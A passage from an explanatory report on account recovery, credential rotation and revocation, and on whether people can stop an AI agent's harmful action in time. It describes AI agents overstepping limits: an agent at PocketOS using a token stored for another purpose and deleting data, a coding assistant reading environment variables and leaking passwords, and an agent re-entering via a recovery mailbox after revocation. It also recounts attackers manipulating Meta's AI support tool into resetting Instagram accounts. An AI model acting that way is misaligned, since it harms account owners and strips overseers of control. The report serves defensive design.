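The first form is safe only if someone remembers to compare the address with the account's records. With the second, an attacker who completely misleads the model can only send the owner an unwanted email. In a related criticism, the developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that Meta had given a chatbot the ability to "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process".

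The second form can't help an owner who has also lost access to the stored mailbox. That owner needs to change the address on the account, which is a separate and more dangerous step because the new address receives every later link. The change needs its own proof of identity and its own approval. High Touch Support in effect let people replace the address without either.

Meta promised to fix the check at "the Instagram recovery entry point" before relaunching the tool, so that the system compares addresses before it starts any reset. It also said it was reviewing similar recovery processes across its platforms. The review matters because a check at one entry point doesn't cover requests made through another.

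### How Meta took the accounts back

Meta listed four steps for containing the attack and returning the accounts. It took the first two on the day it discovered the abuse.

| Step | Effect | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the support tool | The system sent no more links by this route | Attackers still had links they had already received |
| Invalidate outstanding links | Unused links stopped working | Some attackers had already set new passwords |
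| Put potentially affected accounts behind a checkpoint | Nobody could get in without authenticating again | Owners were shut out too until they passed |
| Tell owners to reset passwords and authenticate through verified channels | Owners could regain control | Attackers kept anything they had copied |

It made sense for Meta to stop the tool before returning accounts to their owners, because an attacker could otherwise have taken them again. The checkpoint was also necessary because cancelling a link doesn't remove someone who has already used it, and a new password doesn't always end an open session. Meta gives no details in its letter of the "verified channels", which would have been hardest to establish where an attacker had replaced the owner's email address and phone number.

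The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts, and it did* reported that attacks continued after Meta announced a fix. The newsletter *this week in security* also mentions reports that takeovers continued while owners were receiving password reset messages. Some of these may have been earlier thefts that owners had only just noticed.

Meta could restore control of an account, but not the privacy of what was in it. Meta said it didn't know what information, if any, the attackers had seen, but the accounts gave access to private messages, dates of birth, contact details, activity histories and linked services. People who had written to the owner could also have been exposed, and an owner who knows about the intrusion can at least warn them and check any linked accounts. The Maine entry gives 19 June as the date for notifying users, 19 days after the discovery,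 and records that Meta offered no identity theft protection.

Several law firms announced class-action investigations in June, according to The Daily Hodl (2026), but no resulting lawsuit or regulator's penalty appears to be public. Such cases can take years; the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* ended in fines in December 2024 for a breach that the company had reported in September 2018. In an earlier US suit over hijacked Facebook accounts, the *Class Action Complaint* (2024) accuses Meta of breaking its promises to investigate suspicious activity and prevent harmful behaviour.

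### NIST's recovery rules

The recovery rules in NIST's guidelines, in the volume numbered SP 800-63B-4, are written for US government services. They are nevertheless a useful standard for other organisations, because they specify what a person must present before getting an account back. NIST recognises four general methods:

| Method | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Saved code | The user keeps a long random code offline | It works once, and the service then issues another |
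| Issued code | The service sends a code to a recovery address on the account | It lasts 10 minutes by text or phone call, 24 hours by email and 21 or 30 days by post |
| Recovery contact | The service sends a code to a trusted person whom the user named earlier | It may last 24 hours longer, so that the contact can pass it on |
| Repeated identity proofing | The user proves who they are again, and the service compares the result with its records | It works only if the service established the user's identity in the first place |

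A service may add its own recovery method, such as a conversation with a support agent, if it bases the method on a risk analysis and documents it. This rule would presumably also cover an AI support tool.

Accounts with stronger normal logins have stricter recovery requirements. To recover an account that uses two-factor authentication, the user must provide two codes from different methods, provide one code plus a working factor such as the password, or repeat identity proofing. If one emailed code were enough, an impostor could avoid the second factor by claiming to have lost it. For the most strongly protected accounts, where the owner proved their identity in person, the service must compare the claimant's face, fingerprint or other biometric with the one it collected then.

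Most social media accounts start without any identity check, which limits what a passport can prove later. A genuine passport in the name of Sam Lee shows that the claimant is called Sam Lee, but the service may have thousands of customers with that name, and it never recorded which one opened the account. NIST doesn't allow repeated identity proofing to recover such accounts, so the user has to rely on a saved code, an issued code or a recovery contact, all of which need some preparation before the user loses access.

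When a user adds a recovery address, the service must send a confirmation code there and receive it back before accepting the address. This check catches typing errors and stops people from registering mailboxes they can't read. As the Instagram attack showed, passing it is no evidence that the person adding the address owns the account, so the service has to establish that separately.

The service must also notify the owner of every recovery. It sends the notice to all the electronic addresses stored for this purpose, with instructions for anyone who didn't request the recovery. NIST requires services to support at least two such addresses. If the only electronic address stored is the one that received the recovery code, the service must also send a letter. Otherwise, an attacker who had broken into the owner's email would receive both the code and the warning.

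A notice allows the owner to prevent a theft only if it arrives before the recovery is complete. NIST mentions that recovery may involve "extended waiting times" but sets no minimum. Suppose owners read their messages at random moments, on average eight hours after a message arrives. The chance that an owner has read the notice within *t* hours is then

*P*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/8)

This gives about 2 per cent after ten minutes and 95 per cent after a day. The eight-hour average is invented, but it illustrates how much more useful a one-day delay can make a notice. The delay would add little for a dormant account such as the Obama White House's if nobody was watching the mailbox.

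### Human help desks make the same mistake

Attackers fooled people into resetting passwords long before companies gave the job to AI. In one of the best documented cases, the household products maker Clorox sued Cognizant, which ran its IT help desk, in July 2025 over an attack in August 2023.

According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), Clorox's procedure required help desk staff to direct callers to MyID, a tool for verifying identity and resetting passwords. If MyID wasn't available, staff were to ask for the caller's MyID username and manager's name. After a reset, they were to email both the employee and the manager.

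Clorox alleges that on 11 August 2023 the staff skipped the identity checks. In a transcript quoted by Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), the caller says he can't connect because he has no password, and the help desk worker offers to provide one. According to The Record's account of the court papers, the caller first asked for a new password for Okta, a sign-in service. The worker asked him to connect to the company's private network, and when he said he didn't have that password either, the worker reset both. He then said his second factor wasn't working. According to Clorox, the help desk also reset second factors and changed the phone number that received login codes.

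Clorox puts its losses at $380 million, including about $49 million for repairs. CPO Magazine's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for Alleged IT Help Desk Failures in 2023 Cyber Attack* reports that Clorox also accuses Cognizant of being slow to shut down the affected accounts after the attack. Cognizant told CRN that it was hired for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity (*Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*). In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit go ahead (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). No court has yet decided whether Clorox's account is right.

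If it is, the help desk had the same weakness as Instagram's tool. Clorox had a written rule for checking callers' identity, but the staff could reset a password without following it. Software could have enforced the rule by keeping the reset function locked until MyID confirmed the caller's identity. The fallback was weak even when followed, since an attacker who has researched a company may well know who manages whom. CPO Magazine notes that Scattered Spider, the group blamed for the attack, is known for studying a target's internal procedures and structure.

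At Clorox, according to the complaint, the same help desk staff could replace both passwords and second factors, which made matters worse. At Instagram, the faulty tool could change only the password, so two-factor authentication still protected owners. If an organisation gives these two powers to separate staff, an impostor has to succeed twice, ideally against different checks.

People have one practical advantage over a chatbot because their slower pace limits how many recoveries they can handle. The Clorox attacker allegedly made three calls over two days, and each took up a worker's time. Meta's tool could handle thousands of requests in a few weeks without anyone listening to them. A company that uses AI for recovery can impose a similar limit by capping daily recoveries and alerting staff when the number jumps.

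### A routing table for recovery

Since the owner can't approve a recovery in the usual way, a company could start from the rules below. The evidence they require follows NIST where possible, but the delays and approvers are suggestions.

| Account | Who proves identity, and how | Who approves | Delay | Who can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a working recovery address | The claimant, with a code sent there, plus a second proof if the account uses two factors | The service's automatic check | None | The owner, from the notice |
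| Ordinary, with no working recovery address | The claimant, with a saved code or a recovery contact's code, plus a second proof if the account uses two factors | A recovery specialist | 24 hours | The owner or the recovery contact |
| High-value, such as a business or public figure's account | The claimant, with codes from two methods or repeated identity proofing | Two specialists who check different evidence | 72 hours | The owner, a co-manager named in advance or the security team |
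| Administrator of a company's systems | The employee, in person or by repeated identity proofing | The employee's manager and another administrator | One working day | The employee, either approver or the security team |

In each row, an AI agent can explain the process, collect evidence and open the request. It shouldn't choose where a code is sent, judge whether the evidence is sufficient or shorten a delay. It can put a doubtful request on hold by itself, as it can with a suspicious login session.

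The *Recovery and Fallback Playbook* from ScrambleID, which sells identity software, recommends similar precautions for the riskiest recoveries. A second person has to approve them, and the process deliberately takes between several hours and a business day. The second approval is meant to stop an attacker who passes the identity check from immediately approving their own dangerous actions.

Cancelling should be easier than recovering an account. NIST requires only one factor from a user who reports a lost or stolen credential, even if signing in takes two, because it judges that leaving a stolen credential active usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake. Similarly, during recovery, the owner should be able to click "this wasn't me" in a notice without first signing in. The owner could lose the account if a warning is missed, which is worse than the delay a mistaken click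 causes the claimant.

The right to cancel a recovery can also work against the owner, because a hijacker who already controls the account will receive the notices and can cancel every attempt to take it back. NIST lets signed-in users update their notification addresses, so he may have removed the owner's. To address this, the service could keep sending notices to a replaced address for, say, 30 days, and let its holder dispute the change. When two people each claim to be the owner, the service should stop the automatic process and ask both for stronger evidence.

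Opening a recovery request should not lock the account. If it did, anyone who knew a shopkeeper's username could shut her out on a busy Saturday by claiming to be her. The owner can keep using the account during the delay, and the requester gains control only if nobody objects.

A company with more than one administrator can take its time recovering an administrator's account, because a colleague can do the urgent work while the locked-out administrator proves who she is. If she is the only administrator, the company will be under great pressure to skip the identity checks, and an impostor can exploit that pressure by claiming that everything is down.

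### What about owners who can't prove who they are?

Strict recovery rules can also harm legitimate account owners. In a practitioners' guide from IDPro, an author says that losing the password, the backup codes and every second-factor device means losing a Reddit account for good. Reddit asks for little personal information, so it has little to compare with a claimant's documents. The guide presents account recovery as a trade-off between privacy, security and continued access, and suggests that the right balance depends on the threat.

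This problem is especially hard on users whose accounts have been hijacked. The 2024 suit over Facebook accounts alleges that Meta gave the owners no way to get them back, according to ClassAction.org's *Meta Platforms Sued Over 'Repeated Failure' to Protect Facebook Accounts Amid Alleged Hacking Problem*. People who lost Instagram accounts told 404 Media that they couldn't reach a human. A tool like High Touch Support was meant to help them, so removing it without a replacement would leave many of them locked out.

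An invented example gives a sense of the cost. Suppose 1,000 people ask for accounts after losing every normal means of recovery, and 20 of them are impostors. A lenient process accepts 98 per cent of owners and half of the impostors, while a strict one accepts 85 per cent of owners and 5 per cent of the impostors:

| Process | Owners locked out | Accounts given to impostors |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20 | 10 |
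| Strict | 147 | 1 |

The strict process prevents nine thefts and locks out 127 more owners, or about 14 for each theft prevented. That would be a good tradeoff for administrators' accounts, where a single theft can stop a company from shipping its products, but it might be a bad one for accounts that hold only restaurant reviews. This difference is the main reason to set the strictness of the process by the value of the account.

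A company can also reduce how many owners reach this stage. NIST recommends encouraging users to keep at least two separate ways to sign in, and requires services that send recovery codes to let users register at least two recovery addresses. A company can prompt owners to add a recovery contact with little effort while they can still sign in. A recovery contact also gives people without a passport or permanent address a way to regain their accounts without official documents.

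When a claimant has weak evidence, delay is often kinder than refusal. The service could send repeated notices to every known address for two weeks, then hand over the account if nobody objects. This would suit an active owner who has lost a phone, but it is dangerous when the owner is ill, in prison or dead. Those accounts need a person to review the evidence, and that person will still have to refuse some claims.

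The service could also return an account in stages. The claimant might first regain the username and the ability to post, with old messages hidden until a further waiting period ends. If the service learns before then that the claimant is an impostor, it can delete the posts and return the username to its owner, and the impostor will not have seen the messages. A shop owner could tell her customers that she is back but might have to wait a week to read their old orders.

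## Issuing, rotating and revoking credentials

Companies often have to replace or cancel a credential without knowing which programs depend on it. According to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), the security company GitGuardian found that 64 per cent of the valid secrets it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian is a vendor with an interest in the problem, but it is plausible, as the article's title suggests, that people put off changing a credential when they can't tell what will stop working.

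An agent can help manage credentials because it can search code and settings for uses of a key much faster than an engineer can. This work also gives it power over access to the company's systems, including its supervisors' access.

### What an agent may do at each step

A credential's life begins when someone requests it and a service issues it. Programs then use it. Later, someone may rotate it (replace it with a new one and retire the old), revoke it (cancel it before it expires) or remove it along with an account that nobody needs any more. An organisation could divide the work like this:

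| Step | The agent may do alone | A person decides | The agent must never control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Ask for access for its current task | Whether to allow anything beyond the task's usual access | Who approves the request |
| Issue | Receive a short-lived credential within approved limits | Whether to create a long-lived or administrator's credential | Its own permissions |
| Use | Make calls within the credential's scope | Whether a sensitive call goes ahead | The record of its calls |
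| Rotation | Create the new secret, update programs and report which still use the old one | When to retire the old secret | The credentials of the people who supervise it |
| Revocation | Cancel its own credential, or suspend one under a rule agreed in advance | Whether to cancel a credential that a live service needs | Whether its own revoked access comes back |
| Removal | List accounts that look unused | Whether to delete them | Its recovery channel and the emergency accounts |

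An agent that can edit its own permissions can give itself any other power in the table, so the other limits depend on preventing it from doing so. Access to a recovery channel, which is the mailbox, phone number or account used to regain access to a locked account, can let an agent undo a revocation. If an engineer revokes an agent's password but the agent can read the mailbox that receives its reset links, it may treat the failed login as an obstacle to its task, request a link and sign in again, even without hostile intent. The agent at PocketOS was trying to fix a credential problem when it used a token stored for another purpose.

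Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) describes a demonstration, which Okta built with software it sells, in which an agent held no lasting credential. A security analyst signed in and asked an agent to investigate a production server. Okta's software checked its policy, issued a certificate for that session and created a temporary account on the server. A broker handled the certificate for the agent. The whole process took 37 seconds, and the temporary account disappeared when the session ended.

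The server's own rules also limited what the agent could do with its access. In testing, the model refused to read the server's password file. After a few attempts, it agreed to analyse a map of a program's memory, but the server blocked the command.

Few companies can start with no stored secrets, and an agent may expose the ones it finds. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant read all of the computer's environment variables, which programs often use to store settings and secrets, and leaked live passwords that then had to be replaced.

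### Replacing a secret without an outage

A safe rotation has a period when the old and new secrets both work:

1. Create the new secret and leave the old one working.
2. Give the new secret to every program that needs it.
3. Confirm, from the logs of the service that receives the secret, that each program now uses the new one.
4. Disable the old secret, but keep it for a while in case something breaks.
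5. Delete it.

Suppose an online shop's payment key has three users: the checkout, a refund program and a monthly tax report. An agent that retires the old key first causes an outage, as the first timeline shows:

| Time | Old key retired first | New key added first |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent cancels the old key, and all payments fail | The agent creates the new key, and both keys work |
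| 10:05 | The agent gives the checkout the new key, and payments resume | The checkout changes keys without a break |
| 10:10 | The refund program gets the new key and works again | The refund program changes keys without a break |
| First of the next month | The tax report fails, because nobody knew that it used the key | The tax report still works, and the log reveals that it uses the old key |

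If the shop takes 20 orders a minute, the first approach loses about 100 payments before the checkout recovers. The second loses none, as long as the agent waits for the tax report before retiring the old key. The agent can conclude from the logs that no program needs the old key only after the key has gone unused for at least the longest interval between two uses by any one program, which is 31 days here. A shorter wait relies on the list of users being complete.

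*Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes a rotation that failed even though the engineers kept the old credentials working during the changeover. The team was replacing the credentials that the public-facing part of R2, Cloudflare's file storage service, used to reach the underlying storage. It created new ones at 19:49 and tried to install them in production at 20:19, but the commands lacked one setting, so the new credentials went to a different copy of the program. The team believed production had the new credentials and removed the old ones at 20:37.

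The deletion had no visible effect for an hour, because it took time to spread through the storage system. Then, for 67 minutes from 21:38, every write and about 35 per cent of reads failed, though R2 lost no data. The engineers suspected the storage system, created another set of credentials and installed it in the wrong place again. They found the mistake at 22:36 and fixed it nine minutes later.

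Under Cloudflare's procedure, engineers monitored for errors after removing the old credentials, so they could discover a mistake only once the damage had begun. Errors also appeared after a delay, so an agent that waited ten minutes after the deletion and saw none would have wrongly reported success. Cloudflare now logs the last characters of the credential in use, and engineers must match them to the new credential before they delete the old one. It also moved rotation to a tool that enforces the correct environment, and its procedures now require at least two people to validate the changes.

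People caused that outage. The closest documented case of automation breaking access by changing credentials involved an ordinary cleanup job, not an AI agent, at the search software company Lucidworks in August 2026 (Lucidworks, 2026). The job looked for integrations that customers no longer used. After a code change, it retrieved only part of each customer's list, so it treated active integrations as abandoned and recreated them with new credentials. The old credentials stopped working while customers' programs were still using them.

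The failures began on 5 August and came in irregular bursts, which made them hard to trace to one cause. Lucidworks turned the job off on 7 August and installed a permanent fix on 12 August. Recreating an integration had also cancelled tokens for other features, such as AI widgets on customers' websites. An AI agent with the same partial list could make the same mistake. Lucidworks' job could both flag credentials as unused and act on that result, which is why the table above lets an agent list unused accounts but leaves deletion to a person.

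### What it means to reverse a credential change

Reversing a credential change can mean restoring access for the programs that lost it, ending an intruder's access, or undoing what the intruder did with that access. Each requires different work, and restoring access can let an intruder back in.

At Cloudflare, the engineers only had to restore access. Nobody had stolen the old credentials, so they could have safely put them back if the team had disabled them instead of deleting them. After a leak, restoring the old credentials may also let the intruder back in. This is a problem for systems such as SENTINEL-RL, which require an agent to write an undo script for every action, because the obvious way to undo a rotation is to restore the old secret. It is safer for the script to create another new secret.

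An attack on METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how much work it takes to end an intruder's access. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server, where a flaw in the AI-written software silently turned off the login check (METR, 2026). An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key. The attacker also added an SSH key, a credential for logging in to the server directly, and used about $600,000 in AI model credits over three weeks.

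Cancelling only the API key would have stopped the spending but left the SSH key in place, and the attacker could have read any replacement key that METR stored on the same server. METR revoked all the researcher's access, stopped the server, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. It kept copies of the server and laptop for the investigation, which found that the attacker had taken nothing except the API key. These steps did not recover the spent credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

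Trivy, an open-source security scanner, suffered a second attack because its maintainers didn't revoke all the credentials after the first. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that attackers took a privileged token from the project in late February. The maintainers rotated credentials on 1 March but missed some, and on 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a version of Trivy that stole credentials from its users. Aqua Security contained that attack within about three hours, but the attackers were back by 22 March.

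Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* adds a second possible reason, and both may be true. The maintainers replaced the credentials over several days instead of cancelling them all at once, so an attacker who still had a working token could have used it to read the new secrets.

The overlap between old and new secrets prevents an outage in routine rotation, but it is dangerous during a break-in. If intruders can read the place where new secrets are stored, they can steal each new one as soon as it arrives. The company should first cut off every route the intruders may have, then create new secrets, and accept that some services will stop in between. METR did something similar in May 2026, after a tip that attackers were targeting it. It turned off nearly all its public services, and internal access to sensitive data, while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

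An agent can't judge well from a credential alone whether to cancel it immediately, because that depends on the cost of an outage and on what an intruder could do. On a shop's busiest day, stopping payments for an hour may do more harm than an intruder could with a key that only reads invoices. If the key can issue refunds, the shop should probably cancel it immediately. The owner of the service can decide this for each key in advance, as with suspicious login sessions.

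### How revocation spreads

Cancelling a token at the server that issued it doesn't always stop the token from working elsewhere. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way for a program to cancel an OAuth token. The program sends the token to the authorisation server, which checks that it issued the token to that program and then invalidates it. The standard suits a user who logs out or uninstalls an application but, according to its text, isn't generally intended as a countermeasure against theft. A security team that doesn't have the token or the program's login details has to use the server's administrative controls.

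The server's reply is also weak evidence that the right token has been revoked, because the server sends the same success code whether it has revoked a token or received an invalid one. An agent that submitted a token with a missing character would get a success code while the real token kept working.

OAuth often uses two kinds of token. A program presents an access token with each call, and uses a longer-lived refresh token to obtain new access tokens. If a refresh token is stolen, cancelling it prevents the thief from getting more access tokens, but those already issued may keep working. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that the server cancel those as well, if it can. Any token obtained by exchange may need to be cancelled separately, like the comparison agent's token in the billing example.

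Many access tokens are self-contained. The authorisation server signs the token and writes the expiry time inside it, so a service can check both without contacting the server. This is fast, but the service won't learn that somebody has revoked the token. Suppose a thief steals a 60-minute token at the moment of issue, and the company revokes it after five minutes. At a service that checks only the signature and expiry time, the thief can continue for up to

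60 − 5 = 55 minutes

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines an online check that closes most of this gap. The service sends the token to the authorisation server, which returns whether the token is active. To save time, the service may store the answer and reuse it. If it stores an "active" answer just before the revocation and keeps it for ten minutes, the thief can keep using the token for those ten minutes. Richer notes that highly sensitive systems can turn off this storage, though this increases network traffic.

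The authorisation server can also notify services of a revocation without waiting for them to ask. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines separate messages for a revoked session, a changed token claim, such as a user's role, and a new, changed or revoked credential. A companion standard, the Shared Signals Framework, specifies how to deliver them. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both as final in September 2025, explaining that sessions often last for days or weeks and that services had no standard way to receive security updates after the initial login.

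For the stolen token in the example, the methods compare as follows:

| How the service checks the token | How long the token can work after revocation |
|---|---|
| Signature and expiry time only | Up to 55 minutes |
| Online check, with answers stored for ten minutes | Up to 10 minutes |
| Online check for every call | Until the revocation reaches all the authorisation server's machines |
| CAEP message | Until the message arrives and the service acts on it |

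CAEP works only if both organisations have adopted it, and the receiving service still has to cut off access. Its list of credential types covers passwords, PINs, certificates and the devices people sign in with. API keys, which agents often use, aren't on the list, though a sender and receiver can agree to add them. Companies first tested their products against the final standards in October 2025, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025). A further profile for making CAEP products work together isn't final. The Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) records a decision in September to revise it and restart the review.

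Shorter token lifetimes reduce how long a stolen token works, without any new connection between services. If the stolen token lasted ten minutes, it could work for at most five after the revocation, as long as the thief didn't also have the refresh token. For privileged actions, an online check before every call is usually worth the delay, since these calls are rarer than ordinary reads. The company then has to decide how to handle privileged calls when the authorisation server is down. Refusing them all is safer against thieves, but it can stop engineers from repairing the server.

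The example assumes that somebody notices the theft in five minutes. METR took three weeks to notice one, partly because its researchers were used to heavy usage and strange error messages, and because a dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that had exceeded usage limits. With a delay that long, the choice between the methods in the table makes little difference. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, and now monitors its keys for unusual use.

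### Restoring an old version of an agent

When a new version of an agent misbehaves, engineers may restore the previous one and accidentally bring back withdrawn permissions if those are part of what they restore. For example, a company might withdraw an agent's right to create tokens by deleting a key from the agent's settings without cancelling the key. If engineers later restore last week's settings, the agent will have a working key again. Cancelling the key at the service that issued it would have made the restored copy useless.

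In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose a system for agents that rewrite, copy and replace themselves. It keeps each version's permissions and budgets in a ledger the agents can't change. It treats every installation as a new "generation" with its own number, even if the code is identical to an earlier version's. A restored version therefore can't use its old approvals and needs a new one, supported by evidence from a source the agent doesn't control.

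A new generation can receive no more than the generation it replaces still has. If *P* is a generation's set of permissions, *b* its budget and *s* what it has spent, the rule for a single successor is

*P*(new) ⊆ *P*(current) and *b*(new) ≤ *b*(current) − *s*(current)

Suppose version 5 of a refund agent is allowed to issue refunds and create tokens, and has a budget of £1,000. It spends £700. The company replaces it with version 6, which gets the remaining £300 but not the right to create tokens. Version 6 spends £100 and starts making mistakes, so engineers restore the code of version 5. Restoring an ordinary snapshot could bring back the right to create tokens and the full £1,000. Under Zhu and Wang's rule, the restored code can issue refunds only from the remaining £200 and can't create tokens.

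The company can also revoke a whole line of versions. If it withdraws the authority of version 5, every version descended from it loses its authority too, including the restored copy. A copy that was offline at the time doesn't need to receive a message, because the system will refuse its next protected action. Before any of these versions can take protected actions again, the company has to issue a new grant that doesn't derive from the old one.

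Zhu and Wang's prototype made the expected decision in all 32 prepared cases, each run through two interfaces. A separate program for checking the records rejected all 28 deliberately falsified versions. These tests support the logic of the design, but, as with a broker, its guarantees cover only the actions that pass through it. The guarantees also assume that the system can verify who is sending each command, which the prototype doesn't do. The design doesn't reverse anything an earlier version has already done.

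### Emergency access when an agent locks out its administrators

An agent that manages credentials can lock out its own supervisors even if no one has attacked it. It might remove administrator roles that look unused, or require a type of security key that nobody has registered yet. It might also rotate an administrator's password and save the new one where only the agent can read it. The system that controls logins should refuse any change that would leave fewer than two people able to sign in as administrators.

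The system can apply a change to login rules for a ten-minute trial, then cancel it unless an administrator signs in under the new rule and confirms that it works. This would catch the missing security keys. A trial is the wrong choice for a rule meant to keep out an intruder, because the intruder would regain access if no administrator responded in time.

Emergency accounts provide break-glass access when these safeguards fail. A company could give one each to two named people in different teams, neither of whom runs the agent. Each would keep a physical security key in a safe, and the accounts would work even if the normal login service or the secret store was down. A technical block should prevent the agent from changing, rotating or deleting these accounts, because they have powerful permissions and go unused for months, like the accounts a cleanup agent is supposed to find.

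Any use of an emergency account should immediately alert the security team and all other administrators through a channel that neither the agent nor the account's holder can turn off. An unexpected alert may be the first sign that someone has stolen the account's key. Holders need to practise signing in a few times a year, or they may learn during an emergency that a key has expired.

If an agent has locked everyone out, the holder of an emergency account could recover control in this order:

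1. Disable the agent's identity and stop its running tasks, so that it can't repeat the change.
2. Restore one administrator's access with a new credential, after checking the person's identity as strictly as in any other account recovery.
3. Use the login system's own records to list every credential, role and rule that the agent changed.
4. Correct those changes one at a time, and create new secrets instead of restoring old ones that may have leaked.
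5. Replace the emergency credential and return the new one to the safe.

If nobody can use the emergency accounts either, the company has to prove to its login provider that it owns the system. That can be slow, and an impostor could also try to claim ownership. The company can save time by agreeing with the provider in advance on who may ask to have access restored and what evidence that person must show. It should keep the agreement where staff can read it without signing in.

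## Finding out who could stop an action in time

An emergency account helps administrators regain control after an agent has made a harmful change. Preventing the change is harder, because somebody has to learn of it, reach a person with the authority to stop it and use a control that works, all while it can still be stopped. A company can check in advance whether its staff could do this by mapping its privileged actions and timing the response to each.

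### How to map an action

The map needs a separate entry for each route to an action, because people may be able to cancel a command given in a dashboard but not the same command sent through an API. The routes already appear in the calculation of an agent's effective authority. For each one, the company answers five questions:

1. When is the point of no return? A test on a disposable copy is the best evidence, since documentation may describe only one route. Some actions have several effects, each with its own point of no return. PocketOS eventually got its data back, but nobody could undo the Saturday on which car rental firms had no bookings to work from.
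2. Who would notice, and from what signal? "The engineering team" is too vague. The entry should name an alert and the person who receives it, or admit that the first sign would be a customer's complaint.
3. Whom can that person reach at night, at a weekend or on a public holiday?
4. Who holds the right to stop the action? The person who notices it often doesn't.
5. What control would they use? The entry should give the exact button or command and the login it needs, and record whether it works when the normal login service is down.

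The map should include outsiders who hold a control that the company lacks. A cloud host may be able to freeze a storage volume, an identity provider (the service that handles a company's logins) may be able to end every session, and a payment processor may be able to hold a transfer. The company needs to know each outsider's emergency number and opening hours, and what proof of authority its staff will demand. At PocketOS, making contact was the slow part of the recovery, which took only about half an hour once Crane had reached Railway's chief executive. The recovery reversed an action, but a customer who wanted a host to stop one would probably face the same delay.

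A company can usually let more people stop an action than approve one, because a mistaken stop tends to do less harm than a mistaken deletion. For example, a junior engineer who may not approve deleting a database can still have permission to cancel the deletion.

### The timing test

People can stop an action in time only if

detection time + contact time + decision time + execution time < intervention window

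Detection time runs from the start of the action until a signal reaches somebody. Contact time runs from then until someone authorized to stop the action responds. Decision time is how long that person takes to decide whether something is wrong, and execution time is how long the control takes to work. If detection takes 10 minutes, contact 15, decision 30 and execution 5, the total is an hour, which fits a two-hour window but not a 45-minute one.

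The time needed to decide on a response is easy to underestimate. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. Such an alarm can come from a shortage of capacity, a fraud attack, a bad software release or a badly set alarm, and each calls for a different response. An AI agent took 13 minutes and 35 seconds to diagnose the cause, and the engineer on call then decided what to do. The example comes from the team's own blog and probably shows the agent at its best, so diagnosing other alarms may well take longer.

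Averages can make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose the whole response takes 20 minutes nine times out of ten, but five hours the other time because the engineer on call has slept through the alert. The average is

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 300 = 48 minutes

This is less than a one-hour window, yet people would still fail to stop one harmful action in ten. The delays also tend to occur together, and an attacker can choose a time when they do. At four in the morning, for example, an alert takes longer to reach someone, a colleague takes longer to answer, and a tired engineer takes longer to decide.

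The company should therefore enter the slowest plausible time for each stage. A reasonable standard is a holiday night when the usual contact is away and the first alert has failed. A more extreme assumption, such as every engineer being ill at once, would make almost every action fail the test, and the company could no longer use the map to choose between actions.

If nobody could stop an action in time, the company can add a delay before the point of no return or speed up the slowest stage of the response. If neither is possible, the company has to require approval beforehand or remove the agent's access.

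### The same deletion by two routes

Railway's service before it changed its API in April 2026 shows how much the route can matter:

| | Through the API | Through the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Point of no return | Almost immediately | 48 hours after the request |
| Control for stopping it | None | An undo option in the dashboard |
| Who could use it | Nobody at PocketOS or Railway | The customer |
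| Result of the timing test | Fails in every case | Depends on who is watching |

Even an engineer watching the agent's screen could not have canceled the API deletion because, as Abdelwahab acknowledges, the API offered no undo. Railway's staff had no reason to look at the call, and the company's off-site backups gave no one a chance to intervene.

The dashboard's 48 hours would be enough on most days. If an engineer noticed the request after 12 hours, reached a colleague within an hour, spent another hour checking and needed five minutes to cancel, the total would be just over 14 hours. But 48 hours can be too short over a weekend, and the PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday. A deletion requested at 18:00 on a Friday becomes final at 18:00 on Sunday. If nobody reads the alerts until 09:00 on Monday, detection alone takes 63 hours.

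Abdelwahab writes that Railway's design aims to put the point of no return "as far away from a single click as possible". That gives customers time to catch a mistake, but something still has to alert them to it. If a database keeps working until the delay ends, no outage will reveal the mistake before then.

### One action and a series of actions

Nobody at Meta had a realistic chance of stopping a single Instagram takeover, since the attacker only had to open a reset link and choose a new password. The series of takeovers was another matter. It began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, 44 days later, so the average was

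20,225 ÷ 44 ≈ 460 accounts a day

If the number of victims had grown at a steady rate, discovery after a week would have limited the total to about 3,200 and spared some 17,000 people. The rate probably wasn't steady, because attackers were sharing instructions. If it rose in a straight line from zero, the first week accounted for only (7 ÷ 44)², or about 2.5 per cent, of the total, and discovery after a week would have limited the total to about 500. These figures are rough because Meta's count may be too high.

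Meta turned the tool off on the day it discovered the abuse. Nearly all the delay was in detection, so a faster shutdown control would have made almost no difference.

The timing test also works for a series if the company decides how much harm it could tolerate. If *r* is the number of harmful actions a day and *N* is the largest acceptable total, the window for the series is

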